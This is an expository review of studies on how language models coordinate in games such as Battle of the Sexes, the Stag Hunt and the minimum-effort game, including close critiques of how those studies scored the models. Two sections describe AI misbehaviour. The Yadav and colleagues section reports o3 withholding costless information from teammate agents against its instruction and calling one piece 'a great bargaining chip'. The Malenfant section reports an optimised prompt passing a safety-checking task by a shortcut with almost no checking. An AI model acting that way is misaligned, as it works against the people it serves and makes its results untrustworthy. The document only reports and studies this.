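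Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes against GPT-4. Some played the ordinary version and others the version that predicted first. Those who played the version that predicted first matched its choice more often, scored an estimated 0.74 points higher on average, and were more likely to think they had been playing a person.

### Does 0.992 mean that GPT-4 found the better equilibrium?

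Akata and colleagues also ran the models on six families of two-by-two games. They divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had always chosen what was best for that model. GPT-4 scored 0.992 in "win-win" games and 0.798 in "biased" games, the family that includes Battle of the Sexes. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a score of 1 in Battle of the Sexes requires the partner to give way every time. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a player who takes turns perfectly scores only 0.85.

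In a win-win game, one outcome is the best of the four for both players. If each player ranks the outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties, the other three ranks can fall in six ways for each player, which makes 36 games. This agrees with the study's count of 324 win-win plays, or nine for each game. The 36 games are not equally good tests:

| Type of win-win game | Number | What the players need in order to reach the best outcome |
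|---|---|---|
| Both players have an action that is better whatever the partner does | 9 | Nothing from the partner |
| Only one player has such an action | 18 | The other player must expect the partner to use it |
| Two equilibria, like Hi-Lo | 4 | Each must expect the other to aim for the better one |
| Two equilibria, like the Stag Hunt | 1 | The same |
| Two equilibria, like Hi-Lo for one player and the Stag Hunt for the other | 4 | The same |

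Only nine of the 36 games have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. None is strictly a Hi-Lo game, because a Hi-Lo game gives each player the same payoff for both kinds of mismatch, and in these games no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. In the four closest to Hi-Lo, both players prefer either match to either mismatch.

A high enough score can still show that a model usually reached the better equilibrium. The example games in the paper use ranks as payoffs. If all 36 games do, a player loses at least a quarter of the maximum payoff whenever the outcome isn't the best one. GPT-4 fell short of the maximum by only 0.008 on average, so under that assumption it reached the best outcome in at least 87% of rounds in the nine games with two equilibria, even if it lost no points in the other 27. A model that always reached the worse equilibrium in those nine games and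 played perfectly in the others would score 0.917. Llama 2 scored 0.915 and Claude 2 scored 0.878, so their scores don't establish that they tended to reach the better equilibrium.

But the nine games are easy. With payoffs of 1 to 4, the action that leads to the best outcome is never worse on average against a partner who tosses a coin, and in the Stag Hunt the two actions tie. A player could also get a perfect score by choosing the row that contains its own highest payoff. GPT-4's result is therefore consistent with team reasoning and with several simpler rules. A Stag Hunt in which Hare is the safer choice would have been a better test.

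### What newer models do

Affonso tested 25 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. He concludes that models from different developers coordinate about equally well. The rate is the share of rounds in which the two players made the same choice, averaged over six games. The paper and its supplement report no separate rates for the six, and a match means something different from one game to another:

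| Game | What a match means | Matches in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, two versions | The players coordinated on either one's favourite | 48% |
| Stag Hunt with the example payoffs | Both chose Stag, or both chose Hare | 56% |
| Riskier Stag Hunt | Both chose Stag, or both chose Hare | 63% |
| Matching pennies | Player 1 won and player 2 lost | 50% |
| Focal-point game | Both found the same option | Depends on the number of options |

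In the riskier Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 if both choose Stag and 3 if both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose Stag gets 0 and the other gets 4. Stag is worth choosing only if the partner is at least 75% likely to choose it. The game would be a useful test of whether models reach the better equilibrium, but the coordination rate counts joint Hare the same as joint Stag.

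Matching pennies lowers the average for a different reason. Player 2 wins by not matching, so good players match half the time. If the six games count equally, a pair that matched in every round of the other five and played matching pennies perfectly would score 0.92. The top of Affonso's range is therefore close to the practical maximum for a pair. But a pair could score 0.92 while choosing Hare in every round of both Stag Hunts, so the score doesn't show which equilibrium the models reached.

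The nine strongest models played only against fixed programs, once for each combination of game and opponent. In the coordination games, one program always chose the first option, one always chose the second, and one alternated. Over ten rounds, a model that copied its partner's last move would match the two constant programs about 95% of the time and the alternating one about 5% of the time, for an average of 65%. A model that also recognised the alternation could get above 90%. The score therefore mainly measures how quickly these models adapt to a predictable partner. GPT-4 lacked that skill, and results for the alternating program alone would show whether newer models have it. Anyone could extract those results from the round-by-round data that Affonso published.

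*FAIRGAME* reports results for each game separately, though it tests older models. In repeated Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched fairly well from the start and almost perfectly by the end, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to match in the last round. Near-perfect matching fits Nash equilibrium, but it could come from taking turns or from one player always giving way, and that difference matters for team reasoning.

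### Alternation without a reason

People often take turns in Battle of the Sexes. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone on a related game, Battle of the Exes. People took turns much more often when they could watch each other move before committing. Some pairs alternated almost perfectly. Reinforcement learners in a similar game did worse than random play, so it would be impressive if language models took turns unprompted.

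Some models alternate between actions, but apparently not out of fairness. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen and Granite models on four games of ten rounds each. Across the four games, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents switched action after every round.

One of the games was Harmony, in which cooperating is better for a player whatever the partner does. Neither theory gives a reason to alternate in this game, since switching away from cooperating lowers both the player's score and the pair's total. Yet both players switched after every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs and 498 of 600 Granite pairs.

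Another game was Snowdrift, which has the same structure as Chicken. To take turns in Snowdrift, the players must alternate out of step, so that one gives way in each round and the other does not. But among the pairs in which both players alternated perfectly, 88% of the Qwen pairs and 80% of the Granite pairs alternated in step, so both players gave way in one round and neither did in the next.

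If two such models started Battle of the Sexes on the same option, they would match every round and average 8.5 points each, like two team reasoners sharing the gains, but if they started on different options, they would never match. An experimenter who finds alternation in Battle of the Sexes should therefore run the same models on a game like Harmony. The experimenter could also break the pattern once, for example by having the partner repeat its last choice, and see whether the model adjusts or keeps switching.

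### A proof that some reasoning agents approach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, takes a more theoretical approach. The proof concerns an agent that works as follows:

1. The agent has a list of strategies that its partner might be following, with a probability for each. A strategy here is a complete rule, such as "alternate" or "copy my last move".
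2. After each round, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, so strategies that predicted the partner's move gain weight.
3. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to these probabilities.
4. It adopts whatever plan would do best against that strategy for the rest of the game.

Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because models sample their answers instead of always giving the most probable one.

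The proof assumes that the partner's true strategy is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. This is demanding because the partner is learning too, so the list has to include a rule that describes how the partner learns. The list must also be finite, and the evidence must eventually rule out every strategy that calls for a different response than the true one does. The theorem excludes a class of games in which learning and best-replying can't coexist, but Hi-Lo, Battle of the Sexes and the Stag Hunt aren't in that class, so it can apply to them.

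Under these assumptions, play almost surely gets and stays as close as we like to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The game has to go on indefinitely, and the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

The theorem also doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents approach. Suppose two agents in Hi-Lo each start out nearly certain that the other will play Lo. They will probably both play Lo, which will make them even more certain. If they keep playing Lo forever, the theorem still holds, although each earns half of what they would earn if both played Hi. Repeating the game helps each agent predict its partner, but it can also reinforce a poor choice that they both make.

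Kang also proves a result for agents that predict only the partner's next move and choose the best reply, as in Akata and colleagues' prompt. If all players follow this method without randomising and their predictions become accurate, they eventually play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. In Battle of the Sexes, they then always match, but they might settle on A, settle on B or take turns.

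To test the theory, Kang had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, play five games for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs of each game. He compared three methods. In the first, the model chose directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted before choosing. In the third, it picked the partner's likely strategy from a menu, and a planning procedure then tested candidate strategies against that strategy and selected the best.

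In rounds 190 to 200 of Battle of the Sexes, the Qwen copies matched 100% of the time under all three methods. Two unprompted copies of GPT-4 matched 60% of the time in ten rounds, but the comparison isn't fair because the Qwen copies had far more rounds to coordinate and their prompts listed and described possible strategies. Any match counted as success, so the result doesn't show how the copies shared the points.

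In a second experiment, each copy's prompt described one cooperative pattern and included an instruction to expect its partner to follow it. With the planning method, the copies followed the pattern in 100% of the late rounds of Battle of the Sexes, compared with 0% for the other two methods. When the copies had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, those using the planning method still followed the pattern 78.6% of the time.

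The 0% is odd. Kang lists both a constant match and taking turns as cooperative equilibria of this game. If the prescribed pattern was taking turns, a pair that had settled on a single match would still have followed it in about half the rounds, so the copies must have done something else, such as alternating out of step with the pattern. If the prescribed pattern was a constant match, they may have settled on the other match.

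In either case, the prompt had already specified the equilibrium. The experiment shows that a model with a planning procedure can carry out a joint plan when it expects its partner to do the same, which is one part of team reasoning. The copies didn't have to do the other part, which is to compare the possible plans and work out which is best for the pair.

### When the players can send messages

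Talking should help players coordinate in Battle of the Sexes. If Ann says she will choose A and Bob believes her, he does best to choose A too, and she then wants to keep her word. But Bob would rather announce B. If each player announces their own favourite, they are no closer to coordinating. A player could instead suggest alternating between A and B and say which comes first.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in a game with the same payoffs of 10 and 7, where the players exchanged one message each before every choice. They ran one-round and ten-round games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and repeated each combination ten times.

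Exchanging messages did not help the agents coordinate over the ten rounds. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often, but with them it improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. The messages were long enough to propose a plan, averaging about 500 characters for GPT-4o and more than 650 for Llama in the repeated English games.

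The totals also varied by language. In Vietnamese, Llama 4 Maverick earned as much or more when it could send messages, while in English and Arabic it often earned slightly less. The margins of error were wide, so the safest conclusion is that messages gave no consistent benefit. Buscemi and colleagues measured how long the messages were, but we can't tell from the scores whether the agents proposed taking turns and didn't follow through, or never proposed it.

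Nash equilibrium allows this result, because ignoring all messages can be part of an equilibrium. The result is harder to explain with team reasoning, because sending messages doesn't lower the agents' payoffs, and a pair looking for its best joint plan should use them to agree on one. However, many of these agents had instructions to be selfish and had no particular reason to think of the pair as a team. Results for pairs of cooperative agents alone would be a fairer test of team reasoning.

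Messages may also matter less than the structure of the game. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared several ways for models to communicate in other repeated games, including plain language and numerical signals. Cooperation changed over the rounds in much the same way whether the models could exchange plain-language messages or could not communicate at all. The paper concludes that the game's structure alone explains a large share of the behaviour.

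## Larger groups, risk and messages

A hunter in a two-player Stag Hunt has to trust one partner. In a larger group where the hunt needs everyone, one person dropping out makes it fail for the rest, so each hunter needs much more confidence in each partner.

In a stag hunt with *n* players, each player gets 10 if everyone chooses Stag. A player who chooses Stag gets 0 if anyone else chooses Hare, and a player who chooses Hare always gets 3. If each of the other players independently chooses Stag with probability *p*, a player who chooses Stag gets 10*p*ⁿ⁻¹ on average. This is at least as much as Hare pays when *p* is at least 0.3 to the power 1/(*n* − 1).

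| Players | Chance of Stag needed from each partner | Average payoff from Stag if each partner is 80% likely to choose it | Average payoff from Stag if partners toss coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 67% | 5.1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 87% | 1.3 | 0.02 |

A player who expects the others to choose by coin toss should therefore hunt stag in a pair and hare in a group of four, although the payoffs are the same. With four players, the two formal tests of risk disagree, as they did with three. Harsanyi and Selten's test selects Stag because 0.7³ is more than 0.3, while the global-games test selects Hare because 1/4 is less than 0.3. With ten players, both tests select Hare.

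Everyone choosing Stag and everyone choosing Hare are both Nash equilibria at any group size. Team reasoning recommends Stag at any size if all the players know they are all reasoning as a team. If each player reasons as a team only with probability *w*, and those who don't choose Hare, *w* has to reach the same thresholds of 30%, 67% and 87% for team reasoning to recommend Stag.

These figures assume that partners choose independently, so they overstate the risk for copies of one model that tend to choose alike.

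*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, by Sinishaw and colleagues, includes some team games. Most of the open-weight models fell below the equilibrium benchmark in these games, which means their teams did worse than in any equilibrium where everyone follows the same rule. In two-player games, the same kinds of models had mostly averaged above the benchmark. The researchers didn't test frontier models on the team games, so these results may not apply to the strongest systems.

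### What a message should change

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. In a Nash equilibrium, cheap talk may have no effect. If everyone ignores the messages, nobody gains by making them informative, and if the messages carry no information, ignoring them is a best reply. But there are other equilibria in which everyone says "stag" and then hunts stag. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) cites the economist Joseph Farrell's result that cheap talk can help players select one of several equilibria.

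Whether a player should believe the word "stag" depends on the payoffs. Aumann's objection applies to the example Stag Hunt, where a hare-hunter gains if the partner believes the message and hunts stag. In the four-player game above, a hare-hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so lying gains nothing, while a player who means to hunt stag needs the others to believe it. Messages should therefore work better in this game than in Aumann's.

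Team reasoning's prediction depends on whether the players already know that they are all reasoning as a team. If they do, they should hunt stag without messages, and messages should make no difference. If they doubt one another, they should hunt hare without messages, but hunt stag after a message that provides the assurance Sugden's theory requires or raises their estimate of *w* above 67%.

### One word among four players

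Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran this four-player game with Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The players saw the results of earlier rounds, and in one version each broadcast a single word before choosing. In groups of all four models, the reported cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 48.3% with them. In groups of two pairs, each from one model family, the rate was 52.2% without messages and 50.0% with them.

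The 50% cooperation rate reported for the paired groups with messages doesn't match their payoffs. These groups averaged exactly 30 points per player with no variation, which is what players get if everyone chooses Stag in all three rounds, a cooperation rate of 100%. The most likely explanation is that the calculation counted each broadcast as an action other than Stag, which would halve every rate in the version with messages. The true rate for the mixed groups would then be 96.7%. El Mir and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Lahlou) with this one, give that figure when they cite the experiment.

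On this reading, messages raised cooperation in both kinds of group, from zero to nearly 100% in the mixed groups and from about half to 100% in the paired groups. The paired groups' average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.

In the version with messages, the prompt also told players to send a word that would help them coordinate. The silent version had no such instruction, so some of the improvement may come from that hint. But the content of the messages seems to have mattered, since "stag" made up 73% of the words in cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

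The silent mixed groups are evidence against the stronger form of team reasoning. The prompt described joint Stag as "the best collective outcome", so the players didn't have to work out which plan was best, but they still didn't follow it. The results fit team reasoning with doubt about the others much better. They fit a self-interested player who believes its partners' announcements and makes the best reply just as well. Such a player needs to be 67% sure of each partner to choose Stag, and hearing all three announce "stag" could easily make it that confident. The results also fit Nash equilibrium, but only because it allows Stag or Hare both with and without messages. The data therefore favour accounts in which messages change what players expect, but they can't show whether the players reason as individuals or as a team.

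### When the words are false or incomplete

El Mir and colleagues repeated the game over five rounds, again with one-word messages. When no player was made to lie, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one player always say "stag" and choose Hare, so the group could no longer succeed. The other three players chose Stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth.

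Trying again after the first betrayal is reasonable. A second attempt loses 3 points if it fails and could gain 7 points in each of the four remaining rounds, so it is worthwhile if it has about a one-in-ten chance of restoring cooperation for good. Trying again in the last round makes much less sense, because the liar has defected four times and no rounds follow in which to cooperate. By then, best-reply reasoning and team reasoning both lead to Hare.

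Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to Hare for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama usually didn't switch for good and averaged only 0.45. High cooperation from Qwen or Llama in an honest group may therefore be partly due to a habit of choosing Stag, not just to the messages.

In another version everyone was free to be honest, but each player saw only the messages of two neighbours. When the prompt disclosed this restriction, all four players hunted stag in only 5% of rounds, compared with 70% when the prompt said that everyone could see everything. When the restriction was in place but the prompt didn't mention it, the groups succeeded every time. That prompt also left out the number of players, which may have made the game look easier. But players given that prompt did equally well with and without the restriction, so being unable to see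 some messages can't in itself have caused the failures.

A player who is certain that two neighbours will choose Stag needs only a 30% chance that the remaining player will too. But each neighbour also has a player they can't see, and may hunt hare for that reason. Even if all four say "stag", nobody knows that everybody heard it, so the players lack common knowledge, like the hunters in the global-games argument.

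In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) corrupted actions as well as messages. Five copies of a model spoke in turn, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose Stag. Stag paid 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while Hare always paid 2. A program reversed some players' choices after the model had made them, and the other players saw only the reversed choices. The hunt's success rate fell from 97% with one affected player to 12% with four.

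Most of that fall came directly from the reversals. If all five models choose Stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one Stag is left. Based on the models' original choices, the groups would still have succeeded 78% of the time with four players reversed, down from 97% with one. The models did become more cautious, but far less than the final outcomes suggest.

Choosing Stag is also much less risky in this game than in one that needs everybody to choose it. A player who decides before hearing from the others should choose Stag if each of them is at least 39% likely to do so. If all five had to choose Stag for the same payoffs, the threshold would be 84%. The number of hunters a group can do without may matter more than its size.

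### A game with eleven equilibria

The *minimum-effort game* is a Stag Hunt with more than two levels of commitment. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, gave it to 41 open-weight models in groups of ten. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10, and

payoff = 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − own effort.

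Kumar and colleagues list an effort of 0 as the Nash outcome in their summary of the games, and their score runs from 0 at the best outcome for the group to 1 at the Nash outcome. But every common level of effort is an equilibrium, as they acknowledge when describing the game. If everyone chooses 6, for example, each gets 12 − 6 = 6.

- A player who raises their effort to 7 doesn't change the minimum, and gets 12 − 7 = 5.
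- A player who lowers their effort to 5 lowers the minimum too, and gets 10 − 5 = 5.

The same holds at every level, except that nobody can go below 0 or above 10. There are eleven such equilibria, and in each one every player's payoff equals the common effort. In the payoff-dominant equilibrium, everyone chooses 10. A group at 0 and a group at 10 are both playing a Nash equilibrium, so the score measures which equilibrium a group is near, not whether it follows Nash.

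The risk again comes from the size of the group. Raising one's effort by a point gains 1 if everyone else goes at least that high and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worth doing only if the chance that they all will is at least 50%. A single partner therefore needs to be 50% likely to go that high, but if there are nine partners choosing independently, each needs to be 93% likely.

Despite this, 64% of the results were within 20% of the best outcome. Human groups usually do worse. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which people's average effort fell to about 3 or 4 within ten rounds. The models seem better than people at reaching the best equilibrium in a large group.

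There are two reasons to discount this. First, the main prompt included the statement that everyone would do best if all players chose 10. An alternative prompt without that sentence gave similar results, but only on average across six games. Second, the study measured average effort, while payoffs depend on the minimum. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, but each of the nine loses 10 points.

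Some of the smallest models chose the highest efforts, between 9.9 and 10, but they seem to have chosen large numbers whatever the game. They also took nearly the maximum from a shared pool, which hurts the group, and gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in a game where 1.25 was enough. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 varied their choices more sensibly between games. Their efforts in this game were lower, from 6.1 to 9.5, but the variation between games is better evidence that they responded to the payoffs.

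Kumar and colleagues then tested whether play in the games predicted performance in more realistic work. Teams of agents running the same models analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report on a shared budget. Another model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. After adjusting for general ability, models whose effort was one standard deviation higher wrote reports that scored about 0.02 higher for accuracy, 0.04 lower for quality and 0.10 lower for completeness. The link with completeness was no longer clear in a second analysis. So reaching a better equilibrium in this game predicted slightly more accurate reports, but not better team performance overall. Play in a different game was a better predictor, as models that withdrew more from a pool that both groups needed wrote worse reports by all three measures.

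### Paying to check someone else's work

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds a Stag Hunt from a task closer to real deployments. Two agents each have a case to decide, and each case has one unsafe option that only the other agent can discover. An agent can earn a small reward by answering a question of its own, or it can give up that reward and take a penalty to query its partner's case and then post a warning. The team earns its main reward only if both agents choose the best safe option.

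If agents pass on and use the warnings correctly, the payoffs are:

| | Query | Own work |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Own work** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Both agents querying is payoff-dominant. But if the partner queries with probability *p*, querying earns 0.65*p* − 0.10 on average and own work earns 0.35 + 0.15*p*, so querying is better only when *p* is above 90%. In a group of four where everyone has to query, the threshold for each partner rises to 96.5%. An agent doing its own work gets 0.50 if the partner queries and 0.35 otherwise, so it would have a reason to promise falsely that it will query. Aumann's objection to cheap talk would therefore apply to any promise made before the choice.

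| Model | Chose to query | Team success | Replies in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% | 44% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 20% | 69% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly made the payoff-dominant choice despite the high threshold. Caution can't explain this, because a player who thought its partner was equally likely to make either choice would expect 0.225 from querying and 0.425 from doing its own work. Muse Spark and Fable had low success partly because they failed to answer in the required format. Most smaller open-weight models rarely or never succeeded as a team, sometimes because they queried and then didn't pass on what they had learned. Gemma-2-2B, for example, queried 78% of the time but shared the information only 9% of the time.

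Malenfant also varied the cost of a query, which separates the theories better than the original game does. Mutual querying is an equilibrium only while the cost is at most 0.15, because above that an agent gains by leaving the querying to its partner. But the pair does better with mutual querying until the cost reaches 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. It mostly stopped querying at roughly the cost where querying stopped being good for the pair, well above the cost where it stopped being a best reply. A team reasoner would do this, and so would an individual who cared about the average payoff.

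Another experiment suggests the opposite about the same model. The partner now always queried, and Malenfant varied the tested model's share of the team's reward. When that share was small, querying still helped the pair but left the model worse off. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its share was just below the break-even point and always queried when it was just above, as an individual making a best reply would. Claude Opus 4.8 queried in 46% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, and Fable 5 in 98%, although both could calculate which choice was better for them individually. Whether a model plays for itself or for the pair seems to depend on the model and on how the task presents the payoffs.

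Teams can also succeed with almost no checking. After automatic prompt optimisation, Muse Spark succeeded every time while querying only 0.3% of the time. Its new prompts included an instruction to avoid the highest-valued option, which was the unsafe one in every case. When Malenfant made the highest-valued option safe, success fell to zero.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents help one another when helping doesn't lower their own payoff, so an agent that refuses can't be protecting that payoff. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information and needed one another's pieces to complete tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept a copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

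If each agent counts only its own revenue from a single exchange, sending and withholding are equally good replies. Nash equilibrium therefore allows both, while team reasoning allows only sending. Yadav and colleagues likewise argue that following the instruction and reasoning as a team should be enough.

Perfect play completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

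To find out whether the agents were unwilling or merely incompetent, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time:

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated, model decides whether to send | Sending automated, model decides what to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

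o3 did nearly perfectly when it didn't have to decide whether to help, so it clearly understood the task. In 39% of its private reasoning passages, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". The case against o3-mini is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in normal play and did much worse only when automatic requests arrived every round, so it may have struggled with the volume.

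A self-interested agent could have reason to bargain, since over 20 rounds it might get more information by trading than by giving. But bargaining makes no sense for a team that wants the highest total, because every delay hurts the group and a sender keeps the pieces it sends. A team reasoner who understood the task would therefore share information without added incentives or instructions, but o3's output rose with each. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled its output. Instructions spelling out the best procedure, including "send information to agents who requested it", raised it by 83%.

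## Evidence on how language models reach their choices

A language model could choose Hi for at least four reasons. It could work out that matching on Hi is the best plan for the pair and do its part. It could assume its partner is equally likely to choose either option and pick the better reply. It could assume that a copy of itself will choose whatever it chooses. Or it could recognise the game from its training data and repeat the usual answer. Counting how often models choose Hi doesn't show which of these happened. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that superrational reasoning helps copies to match, but they recorded only what the copies chose, and those choices fit other explanations too.

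### What models write before they choose

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace. Cobben and colleagues collected 12,255 traces in which DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 30B and two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, worked through the stories about AI risk. Another model sorted the traces into eight kinds of reasoning. Its labels matched those of two human experts almost as well as the experts' labels matched each other.

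Total welfare came up 21 percentage points more often in traces from games that reached the highest total payoff than in other traces, and maximising one's own payoff came up 27 points less often. These differences are not clear evidence of team reasoning, because none of the eight categories was team reasoning. Caring about total welfare is a goal, and an individual with that goal will still choose Hare if they expect their partner to.

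The comparison also pools models that behave very differently. The two Claude models reached the highest total payoff in 87% and 79% of the stories, while DeepSeek reached it in 46% and Qwen in 33%. If the Claude models write about welfare more, the comparison would show the same gap even if the writing had no effect on their choices. Separate results for each model on the Stag Hunts alone would be more informative.

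Affonso had far more traces, 545,691, but analysed only their vocabulary. Anthropic's models wrote about "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as other companies' models. In ten-round cooperation games, the Gemini 3 models wrote about "trust" and "reputation" for nine rounds, then switched to words like "strategic" and "defect" in the last. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero in that round, so the vocabulary changed with the choices. But word counts can't show whether a model was giving its actual reason for a choice or only a justification. Hi-Lo also lacks the incentive to defect in the last round that these games have.

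The most relevant traces come from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, where a judging model looked for 17 kinds of justification, including superrationality. As the stated similarity between the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma rose, superrational arguments became more common, reaching up to 96% of traces. Arguments from social welfare remained rare, while maximising one's own payoff was important throughout. Some models treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. In their stated reasoning, these models cooperate because they expect a higher payoff for themselves, which is superrational rather than team reasoning. However, the idea of similarity came from the prompt.

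The same study gives a good reason to doubt that the written argument causes the choice. In one version, the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score doesn't help predict how a partner will play, so no argument about the partner's likely choice could justify cooperating because the score was high. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated the score as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%.

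*The AI in the Mirror* cites research showing that models' explanations of their behaviour are unreliable. One example is gpt-oss-120B, which wrote long arguments that ended with the first option in the list.

A better test is to remove the reasoning trace and see whether the choice changes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open-weight models play 50-round games against copies of themselves. The models either gave only an action or reasoned first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly and defected in almost every round when it reasoned first, so reasoning did change its choices in this game.

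In the Stag Hunt, all four models chose Stag when they answered directly with sampling randomness switched off, so they evidently didn't need written reasoning to reach the better equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, direct answers nearly always led to player A's favourite, which was also the first option listed. When the models reasoned first, player B chose its own favourite more often and the pairs matched less often. If written reasoning were mainly team reasoning, we would expect it to make the pairs match more often.

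### Fitted models of reasoning depth

Another approach is to assume that a model reasons in steps and estimate how many it takes. Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, collected 100 separate answers from each of six models in several games. In one, the beauty contest, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to some fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, a player who expects random numbers picks about 33, a player who expects everyone to pick 33 picks 22, and the Nash equilibrium is 0. The number a player picks is therefore a rough measure of how many steps the player took.

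Most of the models reasoned less deeply than people do, although in two of the three games they could all find the best reply when told what the others had chosen. OpenAI's o1 was the exception and usually did better than people. None of the three games was a coordination game.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 one-shot games, including games of the Stag Hunt type. Their method extends the cognitive hierarchy by letting players make mistakes. A player who reasons for *k* steps chooses each action with a probability proportional to

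e^(*γ* × *k* × expected payoff),

where *γ* measures how strongly payoffs affect choices in that game. Players who reason for more steps therefore make fewer costly mistakes. The researchers estimated *γ* and the average number of steps, *τ*, separately for each game. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest estimates in most games.

Neither study fitted team reasoning as a rival explanation, which matters because a team reasoner's estimated *τ* would depend on the game. A perfect team reasoner would always choose Stag in the example Stag Hunt. In the fitted model, step-0 players choose Stag half the time. Hare is the better reply to that, so players at every higher step choose Stag less than half the time. The predicted share of Stag therefore cannot exceed 50% for any values of *τ* and *γ*, and the best fit to this player is *τ* = 0, which means no strategic reasoning. In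 Hi-Lo, the same player would always choose Hi and get the highest possible *τ*.

A low estimate of *τ* in a Stag Hunt can therefore mean that the model is choosing at random or that it is reasoning about what the pair should do. Comparing its choices across games would help distinguish these explanations. If the cognitive hierarchy is right, a model's estimate from the beauty contest should also predict its choices in Hi-Lo, where the share choosing Hi should be 1 − ½e^(−*τ*) if players above step 0 make no mistakes. That share is 89% when *τ* is 1.5 and 70% when it is 0.5. A model that has a low estimate in the beauty contest but chooses Hi every time must be using a different method in Hi-Lo.

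### Measurements inside the network

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used a technique called the logit lens to examine the models' internal computations. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers. The logit lens shows which action the model would favour if it stopped at a given layer.

On Prisoner's Dilemma prompts, Llama-3-8B leaned towards Defect for the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% in the second-to-last layer and fell to 39% in the last. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override. It also appeared in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where the final probability of Cooperate was 82% and 59%, respectively.

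They argue that these final percentages agree with how the three models play when they reason first, but this is inconsistent with their own numbers. They measure distance from mutual defection, so 0 means that both players always defect and 2 means that both always cooperate. Llama-3-70B scored 0.00, which they correctly call near-Nash elsewhere but count as full cooperation in this comparison. It defected most consistently of the three models, although its internal readings most strongly indicated cooperation.

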